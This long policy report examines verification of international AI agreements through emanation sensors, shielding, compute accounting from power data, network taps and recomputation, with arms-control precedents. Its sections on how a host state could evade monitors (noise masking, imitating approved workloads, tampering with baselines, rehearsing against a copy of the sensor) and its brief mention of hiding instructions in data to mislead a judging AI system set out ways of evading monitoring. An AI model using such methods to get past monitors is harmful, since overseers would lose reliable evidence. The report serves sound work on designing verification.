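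Many secure rooms have much weaker shielding. US agencies handle some of their most sensitive intelligence in rooms built to a different standard, ICD 705, which may call for foil inside the walls but sets no attenuation figure. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, an article from In Compliance Magazine, compared measurements from one such room with those from an NSA 94-106 enclosure. The room performed worse by 55 dB or more on average, and by up to 80 dB at some points, even though it had radio-proof doors and filters. Its windows contributed to the leakage, and the project's requirement was only 10 to 30 dB of attenuation.

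NATO's zoning system treats distance as a substitute for shielding. The strictest of its three levels of protection for equipment assumes that an eavesdropper could be in the next room, about 1 m away. The other two assume that the eavesdropper can get no closer than about 20 m or 100 m, or that the building weakens the signal by as much as that distance would. In open space, a signal is 26 dB weaker at 20 m than at 1 m, and 40 dB weaker at 100 m. An operator with a large site could therefore get some of the benefit of shielding by moving the fence outwards.

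### How shielding changes the example

Shielding affects both the signal of one chip and the shared rhythm. To find a weak rhythm, a listener could compare the average power received in the strong and weak halves of each cycle. The rhythm exceeds the random error in this comparison by a factor of about

z = S × m × √(BT)

where S is the ratio of all the chips' power to the noise, B is the bandwidth and T is the listening time. The table applies this to a receiver 100 m away. It assumes 10,000 synchronised chips, a swing of 50% and a requirement that z reach 5, so that chance is an unlikely explanation.

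| Attenuation by the enclosure | Most that one chip's signal could carry | Time needed to detect the shared rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 290 bits per second | A few cycles |
| 30 dB | 1 bit every 3.5 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 60 dB | 1 bit an hour | 19 months |
| 100 dB | 1 bit in 13 months | 160 million years |

The two columns are not directly comparable. The limit for one chip is a theoretical maximum that no listener would reach, while the times for the rhythm are for an actual method, assuming a perfectly stable receiver and no interference. In both cases, a moderately shielded building might still leak some information, but 100 dB of shielding would leave nothing useful to receive at this frequency. Even with a 30 dB gain from a large dish, the limit for one chip would still be about one bit every ten hours. Horvath and colleagues also concluded that metal shielding would solve the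 problem of leakage at a distance.

A training rhythm of about one cycle per second also produces slow magnetic fields, which pass through metal much more easily. MIRI cites an experiment in which fields below 200 Hz got through 1 cm of copper, while a 100 kHz field did not. But these are near fields, which fade steeply with distance. Around a small source, their power can drop by 120 dB between 1 m and 100 m, compared with 40 dB for a radio wave. A data centre is a larger source, and its long power cables could carry the rhythm further, but there are no measurements of this either.

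### Do AI data centres have to be shielded?

Ordinary security standards largely let the operator decide how to control emanations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that current standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emanations outside classified settings. The main catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an entry on emanations, which Open Security Architecture's *PE-19 Information Leakage* reproduces. The entry tells organisations to protect their systems from this kind of leakage, but they choose the measures, guided by their own policies, their tolerance for risk and the sensitivity of the system.

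NIST is working on guidance for AI data centres. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson, examines threats to the computing equipment. It excludes the building and other physical infrastructure, which a related initiative will cover, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

The strictest proposal does call for shielding. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of requirements for AI laboratories that want to withstand the most capable state intelligence services. It requires filtered power, no wireless devices, and radio shielding around every area with access to protected models. Racks that process the models also need enclosures that meet NSA 94-106. This covers both training and inference, so it would shield the chips whose emissions a treaty monitor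 would most want to pick up.

This voluntary first draft is intended to let laboratories reach that level of security by 2028 or 2029. Security officials from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though according to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. The government standards body NIST (2026) also put a talk about the proposal on the programme of a workshop on AI data centre security.

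For now, many sites are probably easier targets. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy judges that today's AI hardware is likely poorly defended against electromagnetic and other side-channel attacks. Shielding it to the full NSA standard would be difficult because AI racks need large amounts of cooling air, heavy power cables and many optical fibres, and each opening for these could leak signals. Thiergart and colleagues want operators to design such protection into buildings from the start.

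However, a cheaper enclosure may be enough to defeat an outside listener. MIRI sketches one that operators could add to existing racks, with sheet metal around groups of eight racks and bends in the passages for air and cables. MIRI estimates that the parts, including filters, jammers and sensors, would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The estimate is preliminary and nobody has built a prototype. Still, a state willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on chips is unlikely to find shielding too expensive.

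### Why shielding is not evidence of cheating

A state that shields a data centre might be hiding a forbidden training run or protecting its models from theft. Shielding blocks signals from treaty monitors, rival companies and hostile intelligence services alike. If laboratories begin to follow the SL5 draft, a site that complies with the treaty will look the same from outside as one that is hiding a violation.

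Negotiators could try to forbid shielding, or require states to leave certain sites unshielded. This would expose the host state's models to every other listener, including countries outside the treaty. It could also interfere with better forms of monitoring. MIRI proposes its enclosures as part of a verification system, because inspectors who tap a data centre's network cables need to know that the chips have no other way to communicate. Under that system, the treaty would require shielding, which would leave outside listeners very little to detect.

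### What outside listening could still do

A monitor would learn more from detecting a signal than from detecting nothing. Strong emissions from a data centre that its owner had declared shut would need explaining. If the monitor detected no signal, the chips could be off, the site could be shielded or the receiver could be too far away.

Satellite measurements of heat from cooling equipment and grid data on electricity use would usually be better evidence than radio signals that a large site was active, because shielding can't hide the heat or the electricity use. Radio signals change faster than heat, so a listener might notice within seconds that work had started or stopped, whereas a satellite may pass overhead only a few times a day. A shared rhythm, if anyone manages to measure one, could also help indicate the kind of work. None of this would identify a model, but it could give a monitor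 grounds to request an inspection.

Outside listening may work better on a small, hidden cluster than on a known data centre. A hundred GPUs in an office building would use too little power to stand out on the grid or in a satellite image. A receiver on the floor above could be within 10 m, and each chip's signal would be mixed with those of 99 others instead of 9,999, which reduces the crowding penalty from 40 dB to 20 dB. But the monitor would first need a reason to suspect that building, and a treaty aimed at the largest training runs might not cover a cluster of that size.

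## Would rival states trust such a sensor?

Rival states would have good reasons to distrust an emanation sensor. Inspectors would worry that the host state was deceiving the sensor, and the host would worry that the sensor was collecting secrets. Engineers can ease both worries, but measures that reassure one side sometimes worsen the other's problem.

### Deception by the machine's owner

The detectors described earlier are meant to protect a machine's owner from outside attackers. Under a treaty, the suspected attacker is the owner, who controls the machine, can spend months preparing and may know exactly how the sensor works.

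The crudest way to deceive the sensor is to mask the machine's signals with radio noise. Inspectors would probably notice, because the signals would no longer match the machine's baseline profile. A treaty could also ban deliberate noise. Imitation is more dangerous, because the sensor would detect no change if the owner made a forbidden program radiate like an approved one.

The owner could also tamper with the baseline, for example by making the approved software run in an unusually varied way while the inspectors recorded it. The sensor would then accept a wider range of patterns. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) warns that algorithms may be particularly vulnerable when an adversary supplies their training data. In arms control, the monitored state usually supplies at least part of the baseline. The paper also describes how specially designed stickers on a street sign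 can make image-recognition software mistake it for something else. Software that identifies workloads from their radiation might be fooled in similar ways, and high accuracy on ordinary workloads doesn't show how it would perform against someone trying to fool it.

Large AI systems give the owner another opportunity to mislead inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the policy institute RAND, discusses sensors that measure the power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions of AI chips. Inspectors would compare the resulting pattern, or "physical signature", with the one they expect from the owner's declared job. They could learn what to expect by running the same job on similar chips, but chips with hidden features could distort the result.

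Baker and colleagues leave open whether an owner could condense a job to use fewer chip-hours while keeping the same signature. Suppose a declared job occupies 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. If the owner could finish it in 20% fewer chip-hours while the sensors still recorded the full expected pattern, 144,000 chip-hours would be free for secret work. Baker and colleagues recommend research into whether such deception is feasible and which extra measurements would defeat it.

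### Does the sensor have to be foolproof?

Mittelsteadt assumes that a state with enough determination and money could deceive a monitor. But he argues that a monitor can still meet Nitze's standard if it exposes significant violations in time, and that even an imperfect one makes cheating more expensive.

The time inspectors have depends on the violation. A large training run can last for months, so a sensor that exposed it after a few weeks might still leave time to respond. Nitze's standard is therefore easier to meet for training runs than for a drone that first runs a forbidden program in wartime. However, the best evidence that emanation sensors work comes from simple boards like those that control weapons.

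Repeated checks could help inspectors catch an imperfect imitation. If an imitation passed each check with a probability of 95%, and the checks were independent, the chance of detecting it within 30 checks would be

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

An imitation signal that passes the sensor's check once may pass every time, because the sensor compares the same signal with the same baseline. An owner with a copy of the sensor could test the imitation in private and wait to use it until it passed reliably. This would remove much of the uncertainty that is supposed to deter cheating.

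Keeping the sensor's design secret would make such rehearsals harder. SIPRI's *The technology of verification*, a chapter from the mid-1980s, states that effective verification depends on some secrecy and uncertainty about what monitoring equipment can do. Vaynman gives an example from 1979, when the United States feared that the Soviet Union had obtained details of US spy satellites. Members of Congress questioned whether those satellites could still verify compliance with the SALT II arms treaty. But a host state is unlikely to attach a foreign device to its computers without knowing how it works.

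### How unpredictable mirrors make forgery hard

One way around this conflict is to let the host examine the equipment but keep the inspectors' questions unpredictable. Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, demonstrated this with a system for remotely checking that nobody has removed nuclear warheads from a storage room. The system transmits its own radio signal from one antenna rather than picking up emanations, and a second antenna receives the signal after it has bounced off the walls and contents of the room. The received signal is a fingerprint of the room, and it changes if an object moves.

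The host could try to record the fingerprint, remove the warheads and send the recording whenever the inspectors asked. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons Stockpiles with Radio Waves*, Tobisch compares this trick to holding a photo in front of a surveillance camera. The system prevents it with 20 rotating metal mirrors, whose positions also affect the fingerprint. It works as follows:

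1. During a single visit, the inspectors install the antennas and mirrors and have the room sealed.
2. They choose many random arrangements of the mirrors, record the fingerprint for each one and keep the list secret.
3. After they leave, they regularly send the host an arrangement from the list. The host sets the mirrors and must return the new fingerprint within a short time limit.
4. The inspectors compare the answer with their own recording and never use that arrangement again.

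The inspectors might send a request every minute or so, leaving the host too little time to tamper with the room between requests. They can also mix in random arrangements that are not on their list. They cannot check the answers to these, but the host doesn't know which arrangements those are.

Tobisch and colleagues tested the system in Bochum, Germany, in a steel container 6 m long that held empty steel drums. Each fingerprint consisted of 100 measurements of signal strength at frequencies between 3 and 9 GHz. The researchers calculated the difference between two fingerprints a and b as

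d(a, b) = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

where i runs over the 100 frequencies. Over four weeks, repeated measurements of the same mirror arrangement differed much less than measurements of different arrangements. Moving a drum by about 1 mm changed the fingerprint by more than the normal variation, and moving it by about 7.5 mm had as much effect as removing it.

The host could not realistically record every possible answer in advance. Each of the 20 mirrors had at least eight positions that the system could reliably tell apart, so there were at least 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, arrangements. At 0.4 seconds per measurement, recording them all would take about 15 billion years. A full simulation of the radio waves in the container would be about a thousand times larger than the largest that supercomputers could then run.

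Predicting the answers with machine learning is a more serious threat. The researchers trained neural networks on up to 1.28 million arrangements and fingerprints, and could not fool the system when it used 16 to 20 mirrors. They estimated that an attacker would need about 11 million examples to defeat 20 mirrors, or about eight weeks of continuous measurement. Warheads can stay in storage much longer than that, so a real system would need more mirrors. If the time needed kept increasing as it did between 16 and 20 mirrors, defeating 40 mirrors would take more than eight years, but this extends the trend far beyond what they tested.

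### Why a computation is harder to check than a room

Any change in a sealed storage room is suspicious because the room has only one correct state, but a computer's activity changes constantly, so inspectors have to decide which changes are acceptable.

A host could also cheat between requests more easily with a computer than with a warhead. A host that removed a warhead would have to return it to almost exactly the same position before the next request, whereas a computer can switch programs in a fraction of a second. If inspectors sent a model an unpredictable input and required a recording of the chip's radiation within a few seconds, the host could run the approved model, send the recording and then return to forbidden work. To prevent this, the inspectors would have to send requests almost constantly, which would use up computing time, or monitor everything the machine did between requests.

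A computer is also much easier to duplicate than a room. A copy of a storage room would have to reproduce every object and surface that affects the radio waves, and inspectors can make this harder by adding unique objects such as balls of crumpled foil. Manufacturers make chips to be as alike as possible, so a host could use a second machine to answer requests. Small differences between chips might expose this, but a sensor that tolerates normal drift might also tolerate a similar chip.

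Tobisch and colleagues list data centres among the possible uses of their method. It might help inspectors confirm that nobody had removed chips from a sealed space or opened the enclosure around a sensor. It would not reveal whether the host had loaded new weights, because loading a file doesn't move anything in the room. Technicians and spinning fans would disturb the fingerprint, so the method suits a small sealed enclosure better than a working data hall.

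### What the host could lose

The host's fears have a long history in arms control, where states use the same instruments to check treaties and to spy. SIPRI calls verification the "junior partner of military intelligence". Vaynman describes a trade-off between transparency and security. For a treaty to be worthwhile, each side must see enough to detect cheating but not so much that it gains a military advantage. Knowing the location of a military base, for example, might help an inspector check a treaty, but it also gives an enemy a target.

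Covert listening from outside largely avoids this trade-off, because a state that can already pick up the signals doesn't learn more by using them to check a treaty. But a listener outside a shielded building would receive very little. A sensor installed with the host's consent gets closer to the source of the signals, which creates a new risk for the host.

On a weapon, the sensor might record a simple controller's instructions, or radio emissions that could help an enemy recognise the weapon in battle. If it reported by radio, it could also reveal the weapon's location. On an AI server, the host would worry that the sensor could expose its model weights. Published methods cannot extract a large model from the server's radiation, but the host would not know whether a rival's intelligence agency had better ones. A data centre may run commercial, scientific and military work on the same chips,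 so a sensor installed to check one kind of work could pick up signals from the others.

Vaynman argues that a monitoring tool is more acceptable if it gives the parties "demonstrable control" over the information it collects. The host must be able to limit what the tool records and confirm that the limit works. A fixed camera is easier to control than a human inspector because the parties can set its resolution and direction, while nobody can stop an inspector from looking around or remembering what they saw.

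An emanation sensor's bandwidth and sampling rate limit how much detail it can record. A sensor that measured overall signal strength ten times a second could show when a job started, but it could not follow individual instructions. It would also miss the small code changes that Khan and colleagues' detector found by comparing pieces of signal 5 microseconds long, since each measurement would cover a period 20,000 times longer. Limiting the sensor this way to protect the host's secrets would make it much less useful to inspectors.

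Better analysis doesn't necessarily ease the conflict. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, an essay for War on the Rocks, that the software that helps inspectors detect a forbidden training run can also help them infer the host's secrets from the same data. Reports of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, especially when combined with satellite images and hiring records. Inspectors could also store the data and analyse it years later with better software, so the host cannot know how much it is giving away.

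Daley therefore proposes requiring "filterability", meaning that monitoring should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the host check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. He considers it unproven that monitoring of advanced AI could achieve this against a hostile state. He has records of chip use in mind. Raw emanations would probably be harder to filter, because a radio receiver records everything within its frequency band, while the designers of a digital record can choose which facts to include.

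The two sides could also disagree about how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate, not technical calculations. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Negotiators of an AI agreement would have to make a similar judgement about how many sensor alarms should lead to a visit.

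### Reporting only "match" or "no match"

A sensor could protect the host by analysing its recordings on site and reporting only whether they matched the baseline. Nuclear inspectors call such a system an information barrier. According to *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, researchers have worked on information barriers since the early 1990s. These barriers process secret measurements of a warhead's radioactivity and display only "pass" or "fail".

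Such a report contains very little information. A sensor that sent one answer an hour would disclose at most 8,760 bits a year. At that rate, it would take about 64 million years to send a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights. Smaller secrets are a greater concern, since a rigged sensor could send a 256-bit encryption key in less than 11 days. If it encoded the key directly in its answers, it would report "no match" about half the time, and the host would notice. It could also hide information in the exact timing of its reports, but the host could prevent this by forwarding them at fixed times.

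Both the host and the inspectors would still need to trust the device that produces the answers. The host needs to know that no secrets can leak out, including through the sensor's own emanations. The inspectors need to know that the host has not made it report "match" regardless of what it measures. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, open design, oversee its manufacture and examine the finished devices. They also propose tamper-evident enclosures to protect the sensors after installation.

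Both sides could take some sensors apart to look for hidden functions. Suppose the inspectors supply 1,000 sensors, 20 of which they have rigged. If the host dismantles 100 at random, it has about an 88% chance of finding at least one rigged device. If only one is rigged, the chance falls to 10%, and one may be enough to steal an important secret. The host could reduce this risk by randomly choosing where to install the remaining sensors, so the inspectors could not direct the rigged one to the most valuable machine.

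Nuclear researchers have also tried to reduce the need to trust electronics. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* describes detectors that the inspector makes with a complex internal structure that is hard to copy. Before handing over each detector, the inspector shines a laser through it from various angles and records the resulting patterns of light, which should make it possible to recognise a substitute later. The host can X-ray the detectors and choose some at random to destroy and examine.

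*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* avoids revealing the secret measurement at all. The researchers compare an inspected object with a reference object by passing neutrons through it onto detectors that are not electronic. If the reference object would add R counts at a given detector, the host secretly preloads that detector with Nₘₐₓ − R counts. After the inspected object adds I counts, the total is

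Nₘₐₓ − R + I

If the objects are identical, I equals R and every detector shows Nₘₐₓ, apart from random variation. This result confirms the match without revealing the design. The inspector randomly chooses which preloaded detectors to use with which object, so a host with a fake warhead cannot be sure that a false preload will be used with the fake.

An emanation sensor could also subtract the baseline from each new recording, but the result would seldom be as clean. A warhead in storage barely changes, while a computer's radiation varies with its data and with small differences in timing. Subtraction would therefore leave a remainder even when the computer complied with the agreement, and that remainder might contain secrets.

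If the sensor reports only "match", inspectors also could not check the recording for signs of imitation. They would have to rely on the sensor's programming to detect methods of deception that its designers may not have foreseen. One compromise would be to analyse the full recordings in a jointly guarded facility, which Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The inspectors would supply and operate its computers, while the host would guard the outer room and control what information left it. The host might also have to enclose the facility in a metal cage to block emanations from the computers.

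### The precedent of missile telemetry

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar conflict over missile telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to engineers during a test flight. Each side intercepted the other's telemetry to learn how the missiles performed. The signals could help verify treaty limits, but they also revealed military secrets.

The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but never ratified, restricted the development of new types of long-range missile. A missile could count as a new type if its throw-weight, the load it can carry, differed by more than 5% from that of an existing type. Telemetry helped the other side estimate throw-weight. The treaty allowed each country to encrypt telemetry except when doing so impeded verification. The two countries could disagree about when it did, and the United States later accused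 the Soviet Union of breaking the rule. To show exactly how encryption impeded verification, a country might have had to reveal which signals it could intercept.

START I, signed in 1991, was much stricter. It required each country to broadcast the telemetry from its missile tests and, with limited exceptions, banned encryption and jamming. The countries also exchanged recordings of the broadcasts and the information needed to interpret them. Each could compare the recordings it received with the signals it had intercepted, which made the recordings harder to falsify.

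Rival states have sometimes agreed to leave a revealing signal open to each other, as they did with missile telemetry. An AI treaty could similarly ban deliberate masking or imitation of emanations and require the host to provide its own recordings for comparison with the inspectors'. The SALT II dispute suggests that negotiators should list the forbidden measures instead of banning only those that impede verification.

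However, missile telemetry was much easier to use than a computer's emanations would be. Engineers designed telemetry to carry accurate measurements because they needed the results themselves, whereas a computer's emanations are accidental and its owner doesn't need them. Radar also gave the other side an independent view of the missile's flight. Each missile test had a clear beginning and end, while a data centre runs many jobs day and night.

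The secrets at risk are also different. Telemetry could reveal how well a missile performed, but the recipient would still have had to design and build its own missile, whereas someone who obtained a model's weights could run the model on suitable chips straight away.

The closest equivalent to a missile test would be an agreed test run, in which the host ran a declared program while both sides recorded the machine's radiation. The host could limit what it revealed by keeping valuable models and other work off the machine during the test, but the inspectors would learn nothing about what the machine did the rest of the time.

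## Which measurements do designers of AI verification prefer?

Most designers of AI verification would rather meter a data centre's power or copy its network traffic than record its electromagnetic emissions. Power use gives a rough measure of how much computing took place. Network traffic contains a model's inputs and outputs, which inspectors can use to check which model ran. In the most detailed recent design, electromagnetic emissions are mainly a leak that inspectors have to block.

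### No clear verdict on Van Eck methods

There seems to be no published verdict on the emanation sensor that Mittelsteadt proposed in 2021. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres, including satellite images, energy monitoring, whistleblowers, customs data, inspections and automatic reports from the chips. None of the ten is an emanation sensor, but this omission isn't a rejection. The paper describes its list as a first step rather than a comprehensive overview, and its entry on remote sensing mentions "other electromagnetic signatures" alongside visible light and heat.

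Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how inspectors could classify a chip's activity from "non-invasive measures such as power consumption". They judge this "likely difficult" when the monitored party is a well-resourced state trying to cheat. They think it would be more feasible if the state gave inspectors temporary access to its code so that they could record the measurements that known programs produce. This remedy closely resembles Mittelsteadt's baseline profile. Measuring electromagnetic radiation is also non-invasive, so the same difficulty and remedy probably apply to it.

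Baker and colleagues come closest to including electromagnetic emanations, which their sensors could record, but they develop their method mainly for power measurements.

### Accounting for the chips' time

Baker and colleagues want to verify compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could ideally reveal a violation by itself. One layer relies on security features inside the chips, and another on network taps. Three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. The remaining layer uses analog sensors, such as power meters, and is the most similar to Mittelsteadt's proposal.

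Inspectors would use these sensors for an audit called compute accounting. They would estimate how much computing the chips had done in total and check that the owner's declared jobs explained nearly all of it. A large unexplained remainder could be a secret training run. An owner could also invent a job to cover a secret one, so trusted computers would check that each declared job was real by repeating random parts of it and comparing the results.

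Baker and colleagues give three ways to compare the declared work with the total. The simplest is to count chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for an hour. Inspectors would calculate how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that goes into useful calculations. Suppose 10,000 chips work for ten days, or 2.4 million chip-hours, and each can theoretically perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The inspectors assume 50% utilisation, which is common in training. An honest owner who achieved only 40% would declare about 3.46 × 10²⁴ operations, and the formula would account for

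3.46 × 10²⁴ / (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5) ≈ 1.92 million chip-hours

If inspectors assumed that chips ran at 50% efficiency, an honest owner who achieved only 40% would need 2.4 million chip-hours for the declared work, and 480,000 of them would look like a secret job. If inspectors assumed 40% instead, a dishonest owner who achieved 50% could finish the declared work in 1.92 million chip-hours and use the other 480,000 secretly. Baker and colleagues recommend the higher assumption and suggest that inspectors help inefficient owners reach it.

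The central difficulty with compute accounting is that utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and how well engineers have adapted the software to the chips. A chip that answers one user at a time may spend most of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, while a chip that processes many requests together can use each weight many times after loading it. Inspectors can narrow the range by looking at similar jobs on similar chips, but a considerable margin of error may remain.

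### Estimating operations from power

Inspectors could instead estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips use. Baker and colleagues' formula can be written as

N = ∫ P(t) × E(M(t)) dt

N is the number of operations during the monitored period, P(t) is the power draw in watts, and E is the number of operations the chip performs per joule. M(t) stands for the measurements needed to estimate E. For example, a chip that draws 700 watts for an hour uses 2.52 million joules. At 10¹² operations per joule, it would perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations.

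Power is easy to measure, but E is hard to estimate. Raising a chip's clock speed increases its operations roughly in proportion, but increases its power use by more. Moving data to and from memory uses energy without performing calculations. The weather can matter too. While training its Llama 3 model, Meta noticed that its chips' output varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. Baker and colleagues suggest that M could include the chip's temperature, cooling and wear, and "perhaps magnetometer measurements". They mention magnetometers only in passing, to improve the estimate of efficiency, not to identify a program.

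Inspectors would also have to allow for repeated calculations. During training, chips often recalculate intermediate results because this can be faster than storing them and reading them back. If repeated calculations added 30% to a job's operations, inspectors who ignored them would be unable to explain about 23% of the total. A treaty could restrict repeated calculations, but this would make training less efficient.

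The same power reading can also fit different kinds of work. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server could have performed either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and another either 200 of job A or 100 of job B. The owner claims 100 of job A on the first and 100 of job B on the second, but really did 200 of job B on the first and 200 of job A on the second, which hides 200 operations. Inspectors could reject the claimed division of work as inefficient, since an owner who wanted to do both jobs would have given each one to the server that did it better.

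The third method is to compare the chips' physical signature with the one expected from the declared job. Owners might be able to imitate a signature, but the comparison could still support the other methods. For example, software that let an owner exceed the assumed utilisation might also change the power pattern.

Baker and colleagues conclude that analog sensors are best for rules that can tolerate some undeclared computing. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 5% error is equivalent to 5,000 chips. The problem will probably get worse, because data centres are growing and developers need less computing to reach a given level of capability. A few standard meters can measure a whole building, but their readings include cooling and other equipment. Metering every chip separately would be more precise, but it could require changes to the servers and, across the industry, millions of devices.

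### Recognising the type of work from power

Researchers have begun to test whether power use can reveal what kind of job a chip is running. Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe, described earlier, could do so for one data-centre chip. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft from MIRI, describes a system by Hausenloy and Li in which Anthropic's Claude read a record of a chip's power, utilisation, memory use, clock speed and temperature. The system classified jobs as training or inference and estimated the size of the model being run. Claude also reported its confidence and the signals it had relied on.

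Cankaya gives no accuracy figure, so the demonstration is evidence that the approach is possible but not that it is reliable. Some of the readings would also be hard to trust in a treaty, because utilisation, memory use and clock speed normally come from the chip's own software, which a cheating owner could alter. Inspectors could measure power and temperature with their own instruments, but those two readings alone would give them less information.

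A training run can last for weeks, so a monitor could combine thousands of short recordings to reduce random errors. Combining them would not help if the owner had changed the job so that every recording looked like inference.

Even a perfect classifier could enforce only some rules. Baker and colleagues treat workload classification as a supplement to their six layers because it is too coarse to show whether a particular kind of training or use was allowed. Classification would be more useful for a treaty that restricted only AI development, because inspectors could use it to separate training from other work and then examine only the training jobs in detail.

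Some designers would rather make large training runs impractical than try to recognise them. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the connections between chips especially promising. For example, 128 chips could exchange data freely with each other but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. The slow connection could carry users' questions and the model's answers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. The online essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that governments could securely limit these connections to 100 kilobits per second with a year's notice. However, such a limit would not reveal which model the chips were running.

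### Copying the traffic and repeating the work

Network taps provide much more direct evidence about the model. A tap copies the data passing through a cable. Stock exchanges and security teams already use taps. Cankaya wants to place them on the cables that connect groups of AI servers to the rest of the data centre and its users. These cables carry the questions that users send to a model and the answers it returns.

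Cankaya argues that rival states will need this level of detail. Total training operations, or the split between training and inference, reveal little about whether an owner has used an unapproved model or used an approved model for a forbidden purpose. The draft therefore calls for evidence that can identify every individual calculation a model makes, while keeping the data itself inside the facility. The system would work as follows:

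1. A tap calculates a hash of each batch of traffic, the same kind of short code that could identify a drone's software. It sends only the hashes to the inspectors.
2. The owner keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it exactly, along with a record of what each part was for.
3. Some time later, the inspectors choose hashes at random. The owner must feed the matching data into a group of isolated computers inside the facility. If the data is missing or does not produce the same hash, the owner has failed the check.
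4. The isolated computers run the declared model on the recorded inputs and compare the results with the recorded outputs.
5. Software checks whether the work complied with the treaty. Only an agreed result, such as "no violation" or the hashes of suspicious data, leaves the computers.

This process could reveal whether an owner had kept a network's structure but loaded new weights. New weights would usually change the model's answers, so if the owner claimed to be running the approved model, the isolated computers would produce different answers from the ones on record. Two similar models could still give the same short answer, so inspectors might also require hashes of some of the numbers the model calculates along the way.

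Inspectors would not need to repeat all the work. If a fraction p of the owner's records are false and inspectors check n records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks give about a 95% chance of finding a false one. If 0.1% are false, it takes about 3,000 checks for the same chance. A data centre that processes millions of requests a day needs no more checks than a small one. But even 3,000 checks would give inspectors only about a 3% chance of catching an owner who falsified one record in 100,000.

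### Obstacles to recomputation

Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Cankaya proposes that the owner record the details that affect this order, such as the type of chip, the software version and the way the work is divided between chips. Of these details, only the number of requests the chip processes together changes constantly during inference. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding in software for a model with 4 billion weights, but the program is a proof of concept and the method would be slow without further work.

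Neither side would trust the other's computers to do the checking. Cankaya proposes using at least three isolated systems from different suppliers, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. All the systems must agree before any result leaves the facility. The owner can also watch everything the inspectors' devices send out, because a simple glass splitter copies the signal in the cable.

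A faulty chip or a mistake in the checking software could cause a mismatch even if the owner had not cheated, just as a worn chip could set off an emanation sensor. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for such errors beforehand and agree how to investigate them. Checks on how people use a model would raise further doubts, because another AI system might have to judge whether a conversation was about, say, developing a weapon. The owner could try to mislead this system by hiding instructions in the data.

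Building the taps would also be difficult. Baker and colleagues warn that tapping every connection between chips would require changes to proprietary hardware, while taps further from the chips would capture only part of the traffic. The inspectors' computers would need the data unencrypted, or the keys to decrypt it. Inference is easier to monitor than training, because a few hundred chips can serve users with relatively little outside traffic. A large training run would need either taps on extremely fast connections or a single monitored zone around the whole cluster.

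Cankaya presents the design as a working draft and asks other experts to find its mistakes. It is still unclear, for example, how much of a server's ordinary outgoing traffic its owner could explain by repeating calculations (recomputation). *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says that governments could probably introduce recomputation securely with a year's preparation, although it might leave about 1% of the traffic open to abuse.

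### When emanations become a leak

Taps are useful only if nearly all communication passes through them, and radio emissions are one possible way around them. Because these emissions carry information out of a machine, inspectors who rely on taps would have to block them, whereas Mittelsteadt wanted inspectors to collect them.

MIRI's May 2026 study, also written by Cankaya, concludes that inspectors could tolerate leaks of a few kilobits per second, because this is too slow for most large-scale secret work. At 5 kilobits per second, copying a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take more than three years. Chips that train a model together must exchange data far faster than that.

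This tolerance is the main reason MIRI expects the parts to cost less than 1% of the monitored cluster's price. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from a three-week survey of published research, and because manufacturers currently make some of the necessary power filters largely by hand. It also excludes the cost of guards and inspections. If inspectors took apart ten racks to look for hidden devices, they could damage or destroy about $40 million of equipment.

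In Cankaya's design, inspectors would still use radio receivers, but to detect suspiciously strong signals from the servers. The receivers would send inspectors nothing except an alarm. They would not need a baseline for every approved program, so a software update need not trigger the alarm. They also could not determine whether the servers are running an approved model, which the taps are meant to check.

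The defences would make Mittelsteadt's kind of sensor harder to use in the same data centre. MIRI proposes radio jammers inside the metal enclosures, which would also drown out the emanations that his sensor needs. A sensor given the jamming signal could subtract it, and ordinary radios have reduced known noise by 39 dB this way, to about one part in 8,000 of its power. This may not be enough if the jammer is much stronger than the emanations. A power meter would be less affected, because the filters have to let the supply current through.

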